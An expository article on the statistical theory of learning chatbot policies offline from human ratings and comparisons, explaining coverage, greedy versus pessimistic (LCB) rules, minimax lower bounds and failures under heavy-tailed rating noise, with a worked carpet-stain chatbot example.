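# Learning policies from human ratings and comparisons: the negative results, and what pessimistic estimation can and cannot repair

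## The learning problem, the two kinds of human feedback and the idea of coverage

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training a system on a task whose goal nobody can write as a formula. People judge examples of the system's behaviour, engineers fit a reward function to those judgements, and the system learns behaviour that the function scores highly. Language models are the most familiar application. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) uses OpenAI's InstructGPT as its typical case. Labellers ranked several answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings, then tuned the language model to score well on that reward model.

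Since about 2021, theorists have tried to work out when learning of this kind finds good behaviour and when it fails. Much of their work uses a simplified problem, the offline contextual bandit. In a contextual bandit, the learner sees a state, picks an action and receives a reward, and the action does not affect later states. "Offline" means that the learner works from a fixed dataset and cannot try out actions. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give a common reason for learning offline, which is that where patients, students or users are part of the environment, accurate simulators are hard to build and bad experiments have real consequences.

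The bandit model fits chatbots reasonably well. InstructGPT's labellers ranked answers based only on the current prompt, so Zhu and colleagues treat the prompt as the state and the answer as the action. This one-step model leaves out long conversations, in which an early answer changes what the user asks next.

### Prompts, answers and suboptimality

Suppose a chatbot receives only two prompts. In 60% of cases a user asks how to get red wine out of a wool carpet, and in the other 40% a user asks for the capital of Australia. The chatbot has a few possible answers to each prompt, and every answer has a true reward between 0 and 4.

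| Prompt | How often users ask it | Answer | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine on carpet | 60% | Blot with cold water | 3 |
| Wine on carpet | 60% | Pour on salt | 2 |
| Wine on carpet | 60% | Use bleach | 0 |
| Capital of Australia | 40% | Canberra | 3 |
| Capital of Australia | 40% | Sydney | 0 |

The true reward is an idealisation. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* that there is no objective scale for the quality of a chatbot's reply. They still assume that a true reward function exists, that the learner never observes it directly, and that people's judgements carry information about it.

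A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state. In the example the best policy, written $\pi^\star$, answers "blot" and "Canberra". The suboptimality of any other policy $\pi$ is the expected true reward that it gives up:

$$\mathrm{SubOpt}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}\big[\,r(s,\pi^\star(s)) - r(s,\pi(s))\,\big],$$

where $r$ is the true reward and $\rho$ is the distribution of prompts. A policy that recommends salt and gets the capital right has suboptimality 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. One that recommends blotting and answers "Sydney" has 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. The learned policy depends on a random dataset, so theorems bound either the expected suboptimality over many possible datasets or the suboptimality that holds with high probability. An expected value of 0.1 can mean a small error every time, or an error of 1 in one dataset out of ten.

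The table above is a tabular bandit, in which every state-action pair has its own unknown reward, so a rating of the salt answer gives no information about the bleach answer. In a linear bandit, the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $r(s,a) = \langle\theta,\phi(s,a)\rangle$, and the learner has to find only the weights $\theta$. For a language model, Zhu and colleagues note, engineers usually obtain the features $\phi$ by removing the last layer of the pre-trained network. The linear assumption lets the learner use evidence about one answer to estimate the reward of another, but it also lets errors carry over between answers.

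### Ratings and comparisons

A rating is a score that a person gives to one action on an absolute scale. A comparison is a person's statement of which of two actions is better. Datasets of the two kinds have different columns. A few records of ratings might look like this:

| Prompt | Answer shown | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Wine on carpet | Blot | 3 |
| Wine on carpet | Blot | 4 |
| Wine on carpet | Salt | 1 |
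| Capital of Australia | Sydney | 0 |

And a few records of comparisons like this:

| Prompt | One answer | Other answer | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine on carpet | Salt | Blot | Blot |
| Wine on carpet | Blot | Bleach | Blot |
| Wine on carpet | Salt | Blot | Salt |
| Capital of Australia | Sydney | Canberra | Canberra |

In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) distinguish relative feedback, which includes comparisons and rankings, from absolute feedback, such as a numerical score. They report that the term RLHF originally meant learning from relative feedback but now covers both.

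To learn from either dataset one needs a model of the human. The simplest model of ratings is that a rating equals the true reward plus random noise with mean zero. A learner can then treat ratings as ordinary reward observations and average them, which is much of their appeal: most existing algorithms accept them unchanged. Comparisons need a rule that connects rewards to choices, and the standard one is the Bradley-Terry-Luce (BTL) model. Under it, a person shown answers $a$ and $b$ to prompt $s$ prefers $a$ with probability

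$$P(a \text{ beats } b \mid s) = \frac{e^{r(s,a)}}{e^{r(s,a)} + e^{r(s,b)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(s,a)-r(s,b))}}.$$

Blotting has a reward 1 higher than salt, so it wins 73% of their comparisons. Salt wins about one time in four, as in the third record in the table. Salt beats bleach (a difference of 2) 88% of the time, and blotting beats bleach (a difference of 3) 95% of the time. The learner uses the formula in reverse, so from an observed win rate of 73% it infers a reward difference of about 1.

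The formula depends only on differences between rewards. Adding 10 to the reward of every answer changes no win rate, so comparisons cannot show whether all the answers to a prompt are excellent or all are terrible. This does no harm when the task is to pick the best answer, but the learner has to fix the zero point by convention. Zhu and colleagues do so by requiring the weights to sum to zero. Rankings of more than two answers fit the same scheme. InstructGPT's developers split each ranking of $K$ answers into $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so a ranking of four answers yields six comparisons.

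A comparison contains less information than a pair of ratings. The case for collecting comparisons is that people find choosing easier than scoring and do it more accurately, according to some of the empirical studies that Ji and colleagues cite.

The term "preference ratings" obscures the difference between ratings and comparisons, which have different theoretical results. The best-known negative results of 2023 concern absolute ratings. Ji and colleagues proved that a standard pessimistic method can keep a constant suboptimality on ratings even when half of the records show the best action. They contrasted this with a guarantee that a different pessimistic method, using comparisons, approaches the best policy at a rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$ in the number $n$ of comparisons. The rating model allows bias and wild noise, while the BTL model used for comparisons has no bias and only mild noise, so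 the two theorems don't by themselves show that comparisons work where ratings fail. Zhu and colleagues also proved that the obvious way of using comparisons can fail.

### Coverage

Whether a fixed dataset is any use depends on what is in it. Suppose that the chatbot's developers collected ratings in these proportions:

| Prompt and answer | Share of the dataset | Share under the best policy | Ratio |
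|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet, blot | 30% | 60% | 2 |
| Carpet, salt | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| Carpet, bleach | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Capital, Canberra | 4% | 40% | 10 |
| Capital, Sydney | 36% | 0 | 0 |

Partial coverage means that every action the best policy takes has a positive probability of appearing in the data. Full coverage means that every action does. This dataset has partial coverage because blotting and Canberra both appear, but it lacks full coverage because nobody rated the bleach answer.

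The coverage coefficient turns the yes-or-no condition into a number. It is the largest ratio between how often the best policy uses a state-action pair and how often the data contain it. For a contextual bandit it simplifies to

$$C^\star = \max_{s}\frac{\rho(s)}{\mu(s,\pi^\star(s))},$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution from which the records come. In the example $C^\star$ is 10, and the poorly covered capital question alone determines it. If the developers had collected no ratings of "Canberra", the ratio would be 0.4 divided by 0, and by the usual convention the coefficient would be infinite. At the other end the coefficient is 1 when the records come from an expert who always gives the best answer. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, built their analysis around this coefficient because it spans the whole range from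 pure expert data to data collected at random.

Older analyses often required a finite ratio for every policy, including the one that recommends bleach. Jiang and Xie contrast this all-policy coverage with single-policy coverage. In the example, the all-policy coefficient is infinite, while the single-policy coefficient is 10. Much of the interest in pessimistic methods arises because they often need only single-policy coverage, which is the weaker condition.

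However, developers have to assume the weaker condition, partial coverage. They can see which answers a dataset covers, but not whether the best answer is among them, because the best answer is what they are trying to find. How justified the assumption is depends on how the data was collected.

In a linear bandit, the data need to cover feature directions more than individual actions. Suppose an answer's reward is one weight if it is correct plus another if it is polite. The dataset has many ratings of correct but rude answers and of polite but wrong ones, but none of answers that are both correct and polite. The learner can still estimate the reward of a correct and polite answer by estimating each weight and adding them, even though the ratio of probabilities for that answer is infinite. Jiang and Xie give a general version of this, in which a coefficient defined on features can stay finite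 when the ratio is infinite. For comparisons, the data need to cover differences between the features of two answers, which is harder to check in a dataset.

### The greedy rule and the pessimistic rule

The obvious way to use an estimated reward is the greedy rule, which chooses the action with the highest estimate in each state. With ratings in a table, this means picking the action with the highest average rating. With comparisons, it usually means finding the rewards that make the observed choices most probable, called the maximum likelihood estimate (MLE), and picking the action with the highest estimated reward.

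The pessimistic rule subtracts a penalty for uncertainty before choosing. Suppose blotting averages 3.0 over 400 ratings and a home remedy averages 3.5 over two. The greedy rule recommends the home remedy. If the penalty is 0.1 for blotting and 1.4 for the home remedy, the scores become 2.9 and 2.1, and the pessimistic rule recommends blotting. For ratings, this method is called lower confidence bound (LCB), and its penalty shrinks as the number of observations grows. The counterpart for comparisons, pessimistic MLE, picks the policy with the highest worst-case value over all rewards still compatible with the data.

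The home remedy's true value might be 3.5, in which case pessimism loses half a point. In return, the pessimistic rule guarantees a policy that does nearly as well as any policy the data cover well, whether or not that covered policy is the best overall. Rashidinejad and colleagues show this for ratings with bounded rewards and a single state.

### Three kinds of negative result

"Learning from human feedback can fail" is a statement with at least three meanings, and they call for different remedies.

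A method may fail because the data lack the information needed to find the best answer. In that case no method can succeed, because two different worlds produce the same data. Suppose the chatbot must choose between recommending salt and blotting, but the dataset contains only ratings of the salt answer, with an average of 2. Blotting is worth 3 in one world and 1 in the other, and the ratings are the same in both. A learner who recommends salt with probability $q$ loses $q$ on average in the world where blotting is better and $1-q$ in the world where it is worse, so in one of the two worlds the loss is at least 0.5. More ratings of salt would not help. The pessimistic rule recommends salt, which is right in the world where the data cover the best answer and wrong in the world where they do not, and no rule can be sure of being right in both.

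Most theorems of this type are less absolute. For bandits with one state, rewards between 0 and 1 and a coverage coefficient $C^\star$ of at least 2, Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that for every method there is a problem on which its expected suboptimality is at least a constant times $\sqrt{C^\star/N}$ (capped at a constant), where $N$ is the number of ratings. With $C^\star = 10$, the square root is 0.1 at a thousand ratings and 0.01 at a hundred thousand. The bound limits how fast a method can learn, and makes learning impossible only if the coefficient grows as fast as the dataset. Zhu and colleagues prove a similar bound for comparisons in linear bandits, which also grows with the square root of the number of features.

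A failure may instead be due to the algorithm, when another method would have learned the right answer from the same data. In a construction by Rashidinejad and colleagues, the greedy rule fails even though more than 90% of the records show the best action, while the pessimistic rule finds that action. The failure of greedy MLE on comparisons is of the same type, because pessimistic MLE succeeds on the same four-action problem. The negative result for ratings by Ji and colleagues is also of this type. Their learner is given the variance of the noise but not its shape, and a learner given the shape could set a larger penalty and converge. Ji and colleagues doubt that anybody could know the shape of human rating noise in practice.

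The remaining possibility is that the assumed model of the human is wrong. Suppose raters add 1.5 points to long answers, and the salt answer is long. Its average rating tends to 3.5, against 3 for blotting. Even with full coverage and accurate averages, any learner that treats ratings as true rewards recommends salt with growing confidence as the data come in. Ji and colleagues criticize earlier rating models for adding an unknown constant bias to each action, which can reverse the order of two answers. They rule out this reversal in their own model by assuming that a higher true reward always means a higher average rating.

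Whether a problem counts as a wrong model or missing information depends on which possibilities the learner considers. If the learner admits that a bias of 1.5 points might exist but has no way to detect it, two worlds again fit the same dataset. Either salt is worth 2 and its raters exaggerate, or it is worth 3.5 and they do not. Calling this a model failure points to the remedy, which is to find out something about the raters.

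### For every sample size a bad problem, or one bad problem for every sample size

Negative results in this field often come with the gloss that a method fails "however much data there is". That phrase can stand for two claims, which differ only in the order of their quantifiers:

$$\forall n\ \exists P:\ \mathrm{SubOpt}_n(P)\ge c \qquad\text{and}\qquad \exists P\ \forall n:\ \mathrm{SubOpt}_n(P)\ge c.$$

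Here $P$ is a decision problem together with its data distribution, $\mathrm{SubOpt}_n(P)$ is the method's expected suboptimality on $n$ records from it, and $c$ is a positive constant. The left-hand claim allows a different problem for each sample size $n$, while the right-hand claim requires a single problem on which the method keeps failing as $n$ grows. The right-hand claim implies the left-hand one, but the converse is false.

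The result of Rashidinejad and colleagues on the greedy rule is explicitly of the left-hand type, since it says that for each sample size from 500 upwards there exists a bad bandit. The theorem of Ji and colleagues on ratings is easier to misread, because its statement begins with the existence of a bandit and then refers to any sufficiently large dataset. In the proof, however, the bandit depends on the sample size $n$. It has a single state and $n^2$ actions, and the best action gets half of the records while the other half is spread over all the rest. With a thousand ratings there are a million actions, and an inferior action that appears in the data at all will most likely appear once. If the same million-action problem is given a billion ratings instead, each inferior action has about 500 of them, and with still more data the averages converge and the penalties shrink towards zero. Because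 a higher true reward means a higher average rating in this model, the pessimistic rule then ends up with the best action. In any fixed, finite table with partial coverage, the law of large numbers eventually removes the failure, so it persists only if the number of actions keeps growing with the dataset.

The theorem of Zhu and colleagues on greedy MLE is worded more strongly, because it uses the same four-action linear bandit and the same sampling distribution for every $n$ above 1.

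Learning theory calls a guarantee uniform if it holds at the same rate over all problems in a class, and universal if it holds for each problem at a rate that may depend on the problem. The uniform view is standard in the field and is known as PAC (probably approximately correct) learning. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (2020) criticises it as very pessimistic because the worst-case problem may change with the sample size, whereas someone plotting a learning curve adds more data from one fixed source. *Reconciling Universal and Uniform Learning with Q-Aggregation* (2026) gives a class of prediction problems on which no deterministic algorithm does better, in the uniform sense, than always outputting 1/2, although an almost exponentially fast rate is possible for each fixed problem.

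The left-hand claims still matter in practice. A developer has one dataset of one size and does not know which problem it came from, so a guarantee that holds only above some unknown sample size is of little use. The constructions with more actions than records are also less artificial than they look. The possible answers to a single prompt vastly outnumber the ratings that anyone will ever collect for it, so however much data a chatbot's developers gather, most answers will have been rated once or not at all.

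## A bad action tried only once, and why the highest average rating misleads

Suppose users of the carpet-stain chatbot rate its answers thumbs-up (1) or thumbs-down (0). The dataset contains 990 ratings of blotting, which has a true mean of 0.6, and one rating for each of ten home remedies, such as toothpaste and vodka, which each have a true mean of 0.3. The ratings are unbiased and bounded, and 99% of them are for blotting, the best action.

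The greedy rule fails on this dataset almost every time. A remedy with a single rating has an average of either 0 or 1. The chance that all ten remedies get a thumbs-down is $0.7^{10}$, or about 2.8%, so with probability 97.2% at least one has a perfect average. Blotting's average will be close to 0.6, so in that case the greedy rule picks a remedy with a perfect average and gives up 0.3. Its expected suboptimality is 0.29.

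Each of the eleven averages is an unbiased estimate, but choosing the largest introduces error, because an action with few ratings is more likely to have an average far above its true mean. The greedy rule would fail 30% of the time with one remedy in the dataset, 83% with five, and 97% with ten. It also leads the developers to believe they have found an answer worth 1.0 when it is worth 0.3.

More data would fix this. With 10,000 records in the same proportions, each remedy has ten ratings, and the chance that any of them averages higher than blotting falls to about a quarter. With 100,000 records, the chance is below one in a million. The developers have only 1,000 records, but these already contain enough information to choose correctly.

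### A penalty from Hoeffding's inequality

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average can stray. For $n$ independent ratings between 0 and 1, the average differs from the true mean by $t$ or more with probability at most $2e^{-2nt^2}$. The developers want error margins that hold for all actions at once, with probability at least $1-\delta$. They can allow each of the $|A|$ actions a failure probability of $\delta/|A|$ and solve for $t$, which gives the penalty

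$$b(a)=\sqrt{\frac{\log(2|A|/\delta)}{2N(a)}},$$

where $N(a)$ is the number of ratings of action $a$. The LCB algorithm of Rashidinejad and colleagues subtracts this penalty from the action's average rating $\hat r(a)$. With eleven actions and $\delta = 1/1000$ the logarithm is almost exactly 10, and the scores look like this:

| Action | Ratings | Average | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
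| Blotting | 990 | about 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.53 |
| A remedy with a thumbs-up | 1 | 1 | 2.24 | −1.24 |
| A remedy with a thumbs-down | 1 | 0 | 2.24 | −2.24 |

LCB picks blotting whatever the ratings turn out to be. Even if all 990 users had given blotting a thumbs-down, its score would be −0.07. The penalty for having only one rating is 2.24, which is larger than the whole rating scale, so a single rating carries no information at this level of confidence. A remedy would need 23 ratings, all thumbs-up, to score higher than blotting. For a remedy with a mean of 0.3, the chance of 23 thumbs-up in a row is about one in a trillion.

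The algorithm oddly ranks an untried remedy above one with a single thumbs-up, because it gives an action without ratings an estimate of 0 and a penalty of 1, for a score of −1. This does not affect the guarantee, and raising all negative scores to 0 would fix it. More seriously, the penalty relies on bounded ratings, or at least on sub-Gaussian noise, and is too small when raters occasionally give extreme scores.

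### A bad problem for every sample size

Rashidinejad and colleagues construct their bad bandit for every sample size $N \ge 500$ by letting the number of actions grow with the dataset, as $N^3$. The best action appears in about 91% of the records and always gives a reward of $2\epsilon$. Every other action gives $2.1\epsilon$ or nothing with equal probability, so its mean reward is $1.05\epsilon$.

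With 500 records, there are 125 million actions. About 45 of the records are of inferior actions, almost certainly all different. Roughly half of those actions receive a rating of $2.1\epsilon$ on their single trial, just above the best action's $2\epsilon$, and the greedy rule picks one of them. After rescaling $\epsilon$, the greedy rule's expected suboptimality is at least $\epsilon$ for any $\epsilon$ below 0.3, although the coverage coefficient is only 1.1.

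LCB handles the same bandit well. With $\delta = 1/500$, the penalty is about 0.17 for the best action and 3.57 for an action with one record. The large number of actions matters little because the penalty depends on it only logarithmically. If the carpet example had eleven million actions instead of eleven, the penalties would rise by about half.

The textbook *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the greedy rule's loss as non-vanishing "regardless of how large the sample size becomes". In a finite table, this is true only in the weaker sense that each sample size has a different problem on which the loss stays large. With infinitely many actions, the loss can stay large on a single problem at every sample size, because each new batch of records can include actions that nobody has rated before.

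### Why LCB loses at most twice the best action's penalty

The guarantee for LCB has a short proof. Let $a^\star$ be the best action and $\hat a$ the action that LCB picks. The penalty $b(a)$ is chosen so that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every action's average rating lies within $b(a)$ of its true mean $r(a)$. Assume this holds.

1. Subtracting the penalty makes every estimate an underestimate, so $r(a) \ge \hat r(a)-b(a)$ for all actions, including $\hat a$.
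2. LCB picked $\hat a$ because it has the highest score, so the score of $\hat a$ is at least the score of $a^\star$.
3. The score of $a^\star$ is at most $2b(a^\star)$ below its true mean, since its average can be too low by $b(a^\star)$ and the penalty takes off another $b(a^\star)$.

Put together, the steps give

$$r(\hat a)\ \ge\ \hat r(\hat a)-b(\hat a)\ \ge\ \hat r(a^\star)-b(a^\star)\ \ge\ r(a^\star)-2b(a^\star).$$

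In the carpet example, the loss is at most twice the best action's penalty, which is 0.14. Every other remedy is 0.3 worse than blotting, so the chosen remedy must be blotting and the loss is zero.

The penalty of the chosen action no longer appears in the final bound. The same argument for the greedy rule gives a loss of at most $b(a^\star)+b(\hat a)$, and the second term is 2.24 if the rule has chosen a remedy. As Jiang and Xie describe the difference, the guarantee for a rule that uses plain averages depends on the worst estimation error over all actions, while the guarantee for LCB depends only on the uncertainty about the best one. LCB can achieve this without finding the best action. In one of their illustrations, it chooses an action that is neither the best nor the greedy rule's choice, and the loss still stays within the best action's uncertainty.

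It remains to express the penalty in terms of coverage. The best action gets at least $N/C^\star$ of the $N$ records on average, and a standard bound on binomial counts makes it very unlikely to get less than half of that. Substituting this count into the penalty gives

$$r(a^\star)-r(\hat a)\ \le\ 2\sqrt{\frac{C^\star\log(2|A|/\delta)}{N}}$$

with probability at least $1-2\delta$, provided that $N\ge 8C^\star\log(1/\delta)$. With $\delta = 1/N$ the expected suboptimality has the same form up to a constant.

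For a coefficient of 2 or more, this matches the earlier lower bound of order $\sqrt{C^\star/N}$, apart from the logarithm. That bound comes from an example with two actions, one worth 1/2 and the other worth either $1/2+g$ or $1/2-g$, where the second action receives a share $1/C^\star$ of the $N$ ratings. The second action's average then has a typical error of about $\tfrac12\sqrt{C^\star/N}$, and if $g$ is of that size, no rule can reliably tell which action is better. This remaining loss is due to missing information, unlike the greedy rule's failure on the carpet data, which is a fault of the algorithm.

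A learner can solve other structured problems besides the linear bandit when the coverage coefficient is infinite. Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2025), in *On The Statistical Complexity of Offline Decision-Making*, give an example in which the actions are numbers between −1 and 1 and the reward jumps from 0 to 1 at an unknown threshold. The data thin out so quickly near the threshold that the coverage coefficient is infinite, but a learner can still locate the threshold, though more slowly. They measure the difficulty by an exponent $\rho$, and for $\rho \ge 1$ the loss shrinks roughly like $n^{-1/(2\rho)}$ in the number of ratings $n$. This is the familiar $1/\sqrt n$ when $\rho=1$, but when $\rho=2$, halving the loss takes sixteen times as many ratings. Their algorithm is also pessimistic, using the lowest value consistent with the data.

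### When ignoring the ratings works better

In the carpet example, an even simpler rule finds the right answer by picking the action with the most ratings and ignoring what the ratings were. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that in a single-state bandit this rule beats LCB whenever the best action accounts for more than half of the data. With a coverage coefficient of 1.1, the rule's expected loss is at most about $e^{-0.55N}$, which is negligible after a hundred records. LCB's loss is only guaranteed to be at most of order $1/\sqrt N$, up to a logarithm.

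LCB behaves more like the most-rated rule as the penalty grows and more like the greedy rule as it shrinks. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no fixed penalty setting is optimal for coefficients both below and above 2. When the coefficient is above 2, the most-rated rule can fail completely because a bad action may have the most records.

The most-rated rule also stops being safe when there are several prompts. Suppose that one prompt accounts for 1% of use. A coverage coefficient of 1.1 requires only that about 0.9% of the records show the best answer to it, and up to 9% of the records could show a single bad answer to the same prompt. The bad answer would then outnumber the best one ten to one. For problems with $S \ge 2$ states, Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that LCB has an expected suboptimality of order

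$$\sqrt{\frac{S(C^\star-1)}{N}}+\frac{S}{N},$$

up to logarithms, and that no method does better at any value of $C^\star$. When the data come from a perfect expert the first term vanishes and the loss falls like $1/N$.

That theorem gives rates, but its constants are too large to be useful in practice. Its penalty has a factor of 2,000 under the square root, compared with 1/2 in the single-state version. With two prompts, eleven answers and $\delta=1/1000$, an answer would need more than 20,000 ratings before its penalty fell to the width of the rating scale.

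### Cases in which pessimism loses

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, dispute the claim in early theoretical work that pessimism is the optimal choice for offline learning. They consider rules that add $\alpha/\sqrt{n_i}$ to the average rating of each action $i$, where $n_i$ is the action's number of ratings. A negative $\alpha$ gives LCB, $\alpha=0$ gives the greedy rule, and a positive $\alpha$ gives the optimistic rule, upper confidence bound (UCB), which favours actions with few ratings.

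Xiao and colleagues hold the counts fixed and ask how much each rule loses under the worst possible rewards. Under those rewards, every method loses at least a constant times $1/\sqrt{n_{\min}}$, where $n_{\min}$ is the smallest count. LCB, UCB, the greedy rule and everything between them lose at most that much times a logarithmic factor, so they are all equally good by this criterion, which is called minimax optimality.

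The carpet data show how this can be true. Suppose the counts are the same, but the ten remedies really earn a thumbs-up 90% of the time. LCB still picks blotting for the same reason as before, but that choice is now a mistake.

| Rule | Expected loss if the remedies are worth 0.3 | Expected loss if the remedies are worth 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.29 | almost 0 |
| LCB | 0 | 0.30 |
| UCB | 0.30 | 0 |

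Each rule loses about 0.3 in some case. The upper bound for LCB still holds, but it gives no useful guarantee when the remedies are excellent, because each of the best actions then has only 0.1% of the records and the coverage coefficient is 1,000, as large as the dataset. Rashidinejad and colleagues take the worst case only over problems in which the data cover the best action, while Xiao and colleagues allow the best action to be the one with the fewest ratings. LCB's advantage over the greedy rule therefore depends on the assumption of partial coverage.

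Tossing a coin between blotting and a remedy would lose 0.15 in either case, a smaller worst-case loss than under any of the three rules. Jiang and Xie make a similar point with a two-action example. LCB maximises the reward one can guarantee, which under uncertainty differs from minimising the worst-case loss relative to the best action.

Xiao and colleagues also rule out a more ambitious standard, under which a single rule would come close to the best achievable loss on each individual problem. For any rule, there are problems on which some other minimax-optimal rule has a loss smaller by an arbitrarily large factor. But in their proof this factor grows as both losses shrink towards zero, so the difference between the losses shrinks too. With 100 ratings of each of two actions, the even-handed rule in their construction picks the wrong one less than once in a trillion times. The other rule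 is wrong even less often because it favours the action that happens to be right.

### The criterion under which pessimism wins

To separate the rules, Xiao and colleagues divide each rule's loss by a measure of the problem's difficulty, which is the smallest error one could achieve in estimating the best action's value if told which action it was. LCB's worst ratio grows no faster than the square root of the logarithm of the total number of ratings. For UCB and the greedy rule, the ratio outgrows this rate by an unlimited factor on some sequences of datasets.

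The carpet example shows roughly how each rule's loss compares with the standard error of the relevant estimate. If the remedies are bad, blotting is the best action, and 990 ratings estimate its value with a standard error of 0.016. The greedy rule's loss of 0.29 is nearly nineteen times that. If the remedies are excellent, a single rating estimates the value of one of them with a standard error of 0.3, about the same size as LCB's loss of 0.30.

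The proof that LCB loses at most twice the best action's penalty already suggested this, since the penalty measures how hard that action's value is to predict. Xiao and colleagues suspect that the inequality was folklore before it was published. They use their criterion to characterise pessimism, and pessimism helps when the data contain enough information to predict the best action's value. The criterion is not a neutral reason to prefer LCB, because it allows a large loss exactly where LCB is prone to one. Users who never hear about an excellent remedy lose the same benefit however hard its value was to estimate.

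A more practical argument for LCB is that the conditions it needs are more common. It does well if at least one good action has many ratings. UCB needs many ratings of every action worse than some good one, and the greedy rule's guarantee needs both conditions. Suppose that $m$ out of $k$ actions, chosen at random, have unlimited ratings and the others have one each. Xiao and colleagues show that LCB's upper bound on loss is then lower than UCB's with probability at least $1-m!\,(k-m)!/k!$. This minimum is 50% when one of two actions has unlimited ratings, and 99.6% when five of ten do. The result compares bounds, not actual losses, but in their simulations on synthetic bandits LCB was also the best of the three rules on nearly all instances once there were many actions.

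Developers do not choose at random which answers to have rated. If the rated answers came from a reasonably good earlier model, the case for LCB is presumably stronger than in this calculation. It is weaker if the developers can keep collecting ratings after release. Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari (2025), in *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning*, conclude that LCB suits a short deployment and UCB a long one. Trying the remedies makes the chatbot's answers worse at first, but over a long enough period the benefit of finding any that work makes up for this.

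All of these comparisons assume that some actions have many more ratings than others. If every action has the same number, the penalties are equal and LCB picks the same action as the greedy rule. *Is Offline Decision Making Possible with Only Few Samples?* (2024) tests an extreme case with 10,000 actions and one observation of each. The greedy rule picks an action whose observed reward is above 1.5, but in this bandit only actions with a true mean of zero can produce rewards that high. LCB therefore also picks a zero-mean action, and it can guarantee only that the action's value is at least −1.5.

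## Ratings with occasional extreme scores, where the usual penalty is too small

Hoeffding's inequality works for thumbs-up ratings because no rating can be far from the mean. Suppose the chatbot instead asks users how many dollars an answer saved or cost them. These ratings have no upper or lower limit, and a user will occasionally report a very large amount.

For example, suppose each report is the answer's true value plus an error $e|e|$, where $e$ is a standard normal variable. Multiplying $e$ by its own size makes small errors smaller and large errors larger without changing their sign. The errors average zero and have variance 3. Half of them are smaller than 46 cents in either direction, but about one report in 370 is off by more than $9. Normal noise with the same variance would produce an error that large about once in five million reports.

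For normal noise with variance $V$, one state and $A$ actions, the usual LCB penalty after $m$ ratings is

$$b_m=\sqrt{\frac{2V\log(A/\delta)}{m}}.$$

For ratings between 0 and 1, whose variance is at most 1/4, this is nearly the same as the Hoeffding penalty. The next table gives results for the noise $e|e|$ with one rating per action and $\delta=0.1$. The typical largest error is the median of the largest of the $A$ errors.

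| Actions, with one rating each | Typical largest error | Usual penalty | Penalty fitted to this noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.1 | 6.4 | 13.8 |
| 10,000 | 14.5 | 8.3 | 23.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 23.3 | 9.8 | 32.2 |

With a hundred actions, the usual penalty is about as large as the worst error. With a million, it is less than half the worst error, so subtracting it will still leave a high score for some action whose rating was too high by chance.

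The usual penalty is too small because large errors are more common here than under normal noise. The chance that $e|e|$ exceeds $t$ falls roughly like $e^{-t/2}$, so the largest of $A$ errors grows roughly like $2\log A$. The usual penalty is based on normal noise, for which the chance falls like $e^{-t^2/(2V)}$ and the largest error grows only like $\sqrt{2V\log A}$. The last column of the table is $2\log(A/\delta)$, which is large enough for a single rating at any number of actions. If the noise is $e^3$, the gap is even wider, and with a million actions the largest error is about 112 while the usual penalty is 22.

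### The theorem and how its proof works

Ji and colleagues prove a theorem about this mismatch. In their model, a person's rating is $h(r,\varepsilon)$, where $r$ is the true reward and $\varepsilon$ is a normal variable. For each fixed reward, $h$ is a polynomial of degree $q$ in $\varepsilon$, and the ratings are distributed symmetrically around their mean. The learner runs LCB with a penalty of the usual form. It knows the variance up to a constant factor, and the 2 in the penalty can be replaced by any constant.

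Their Theorem 1 states that for $q\ge2$ there is a one-state bandit with a coverage coefficient of 2 on which LCB's expected suboptimality is at least a constant fraction of the reward range, once the number of records $n$ is large enough. For $q=1$ the noise is normal and LCB works.

Read strictly, the theorem starts at degree 3. A polynomial of even degree goes to infinity in the same direction on both sides, so its values cannot be distributed symmetrically around a mean. For degree 2, Ji and colleagues use $\varepsilon|\varepsilon|$, which is not a polynomial. The argument still holds because its values of large magnitude are exactly as common as those of $\varepsilon^2$.

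The proof runs as follows.

1. The bandit is the one described earlier, with $n^2$ actions and about half of the records on the best one. Every other action is worse by a fixed fraction of the reward range.
2. About $n/2$ records then fall on inferior actions. There are so many of these actions that, for large $n$, the records all concern different ones with a probability of about 88%. (Ji and colleagues need only the weaker figure of $1/e$.)
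3. An inferior action with one rating beats the best action if its error exceeds the penalty plus the difference in value. An inequality that Latała published in 2006 puts the chance of this at no less than the order of $\exp\big(-K(\log(n^2/\delta))^{1/q}\big)$ for some constant $K$.
4. If $q=1$, that chance is a negative power of $n$, and a large enough penalty makes it negligible even across $n/2$ actions. If $q\ge2$, it shrinks more slowly than any power of $n$. With $n/2$ actions, at least one of them will eventually beat the best action almost every time.

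Ji and colleagues show only that the failure probability is at least 20%. A direct calculation, not in their paper, shows how this probability changes for the noise $e|e|$. Let the best answer be worth $2 and all others $1, and let $\delta=0.1$.

| Records | Actions | Penalty for one rating | Chance that LCB picks an inferior action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 8.3 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 9.8 | 27% |
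| 10,000 | 100 million | 11.2 | 74% |
| 100,000 | 10 billion | 12.3 | 99.9% |

An inferior choice costs $1, so the last column is also the expected loss in dollars.

Each row of the table is a different bandit, because the actions and their sampling probabilities in the proof depend on $n$. If we keep the 10,000-action problem in the first row and add data, the chance of a wrong choice first rises, to about 98% at 10,000 records, because more of the inferior actions have at least one rating. By a million records, each inferior action has about fifty ratings, and the chance of a wrong choice is practically zero.

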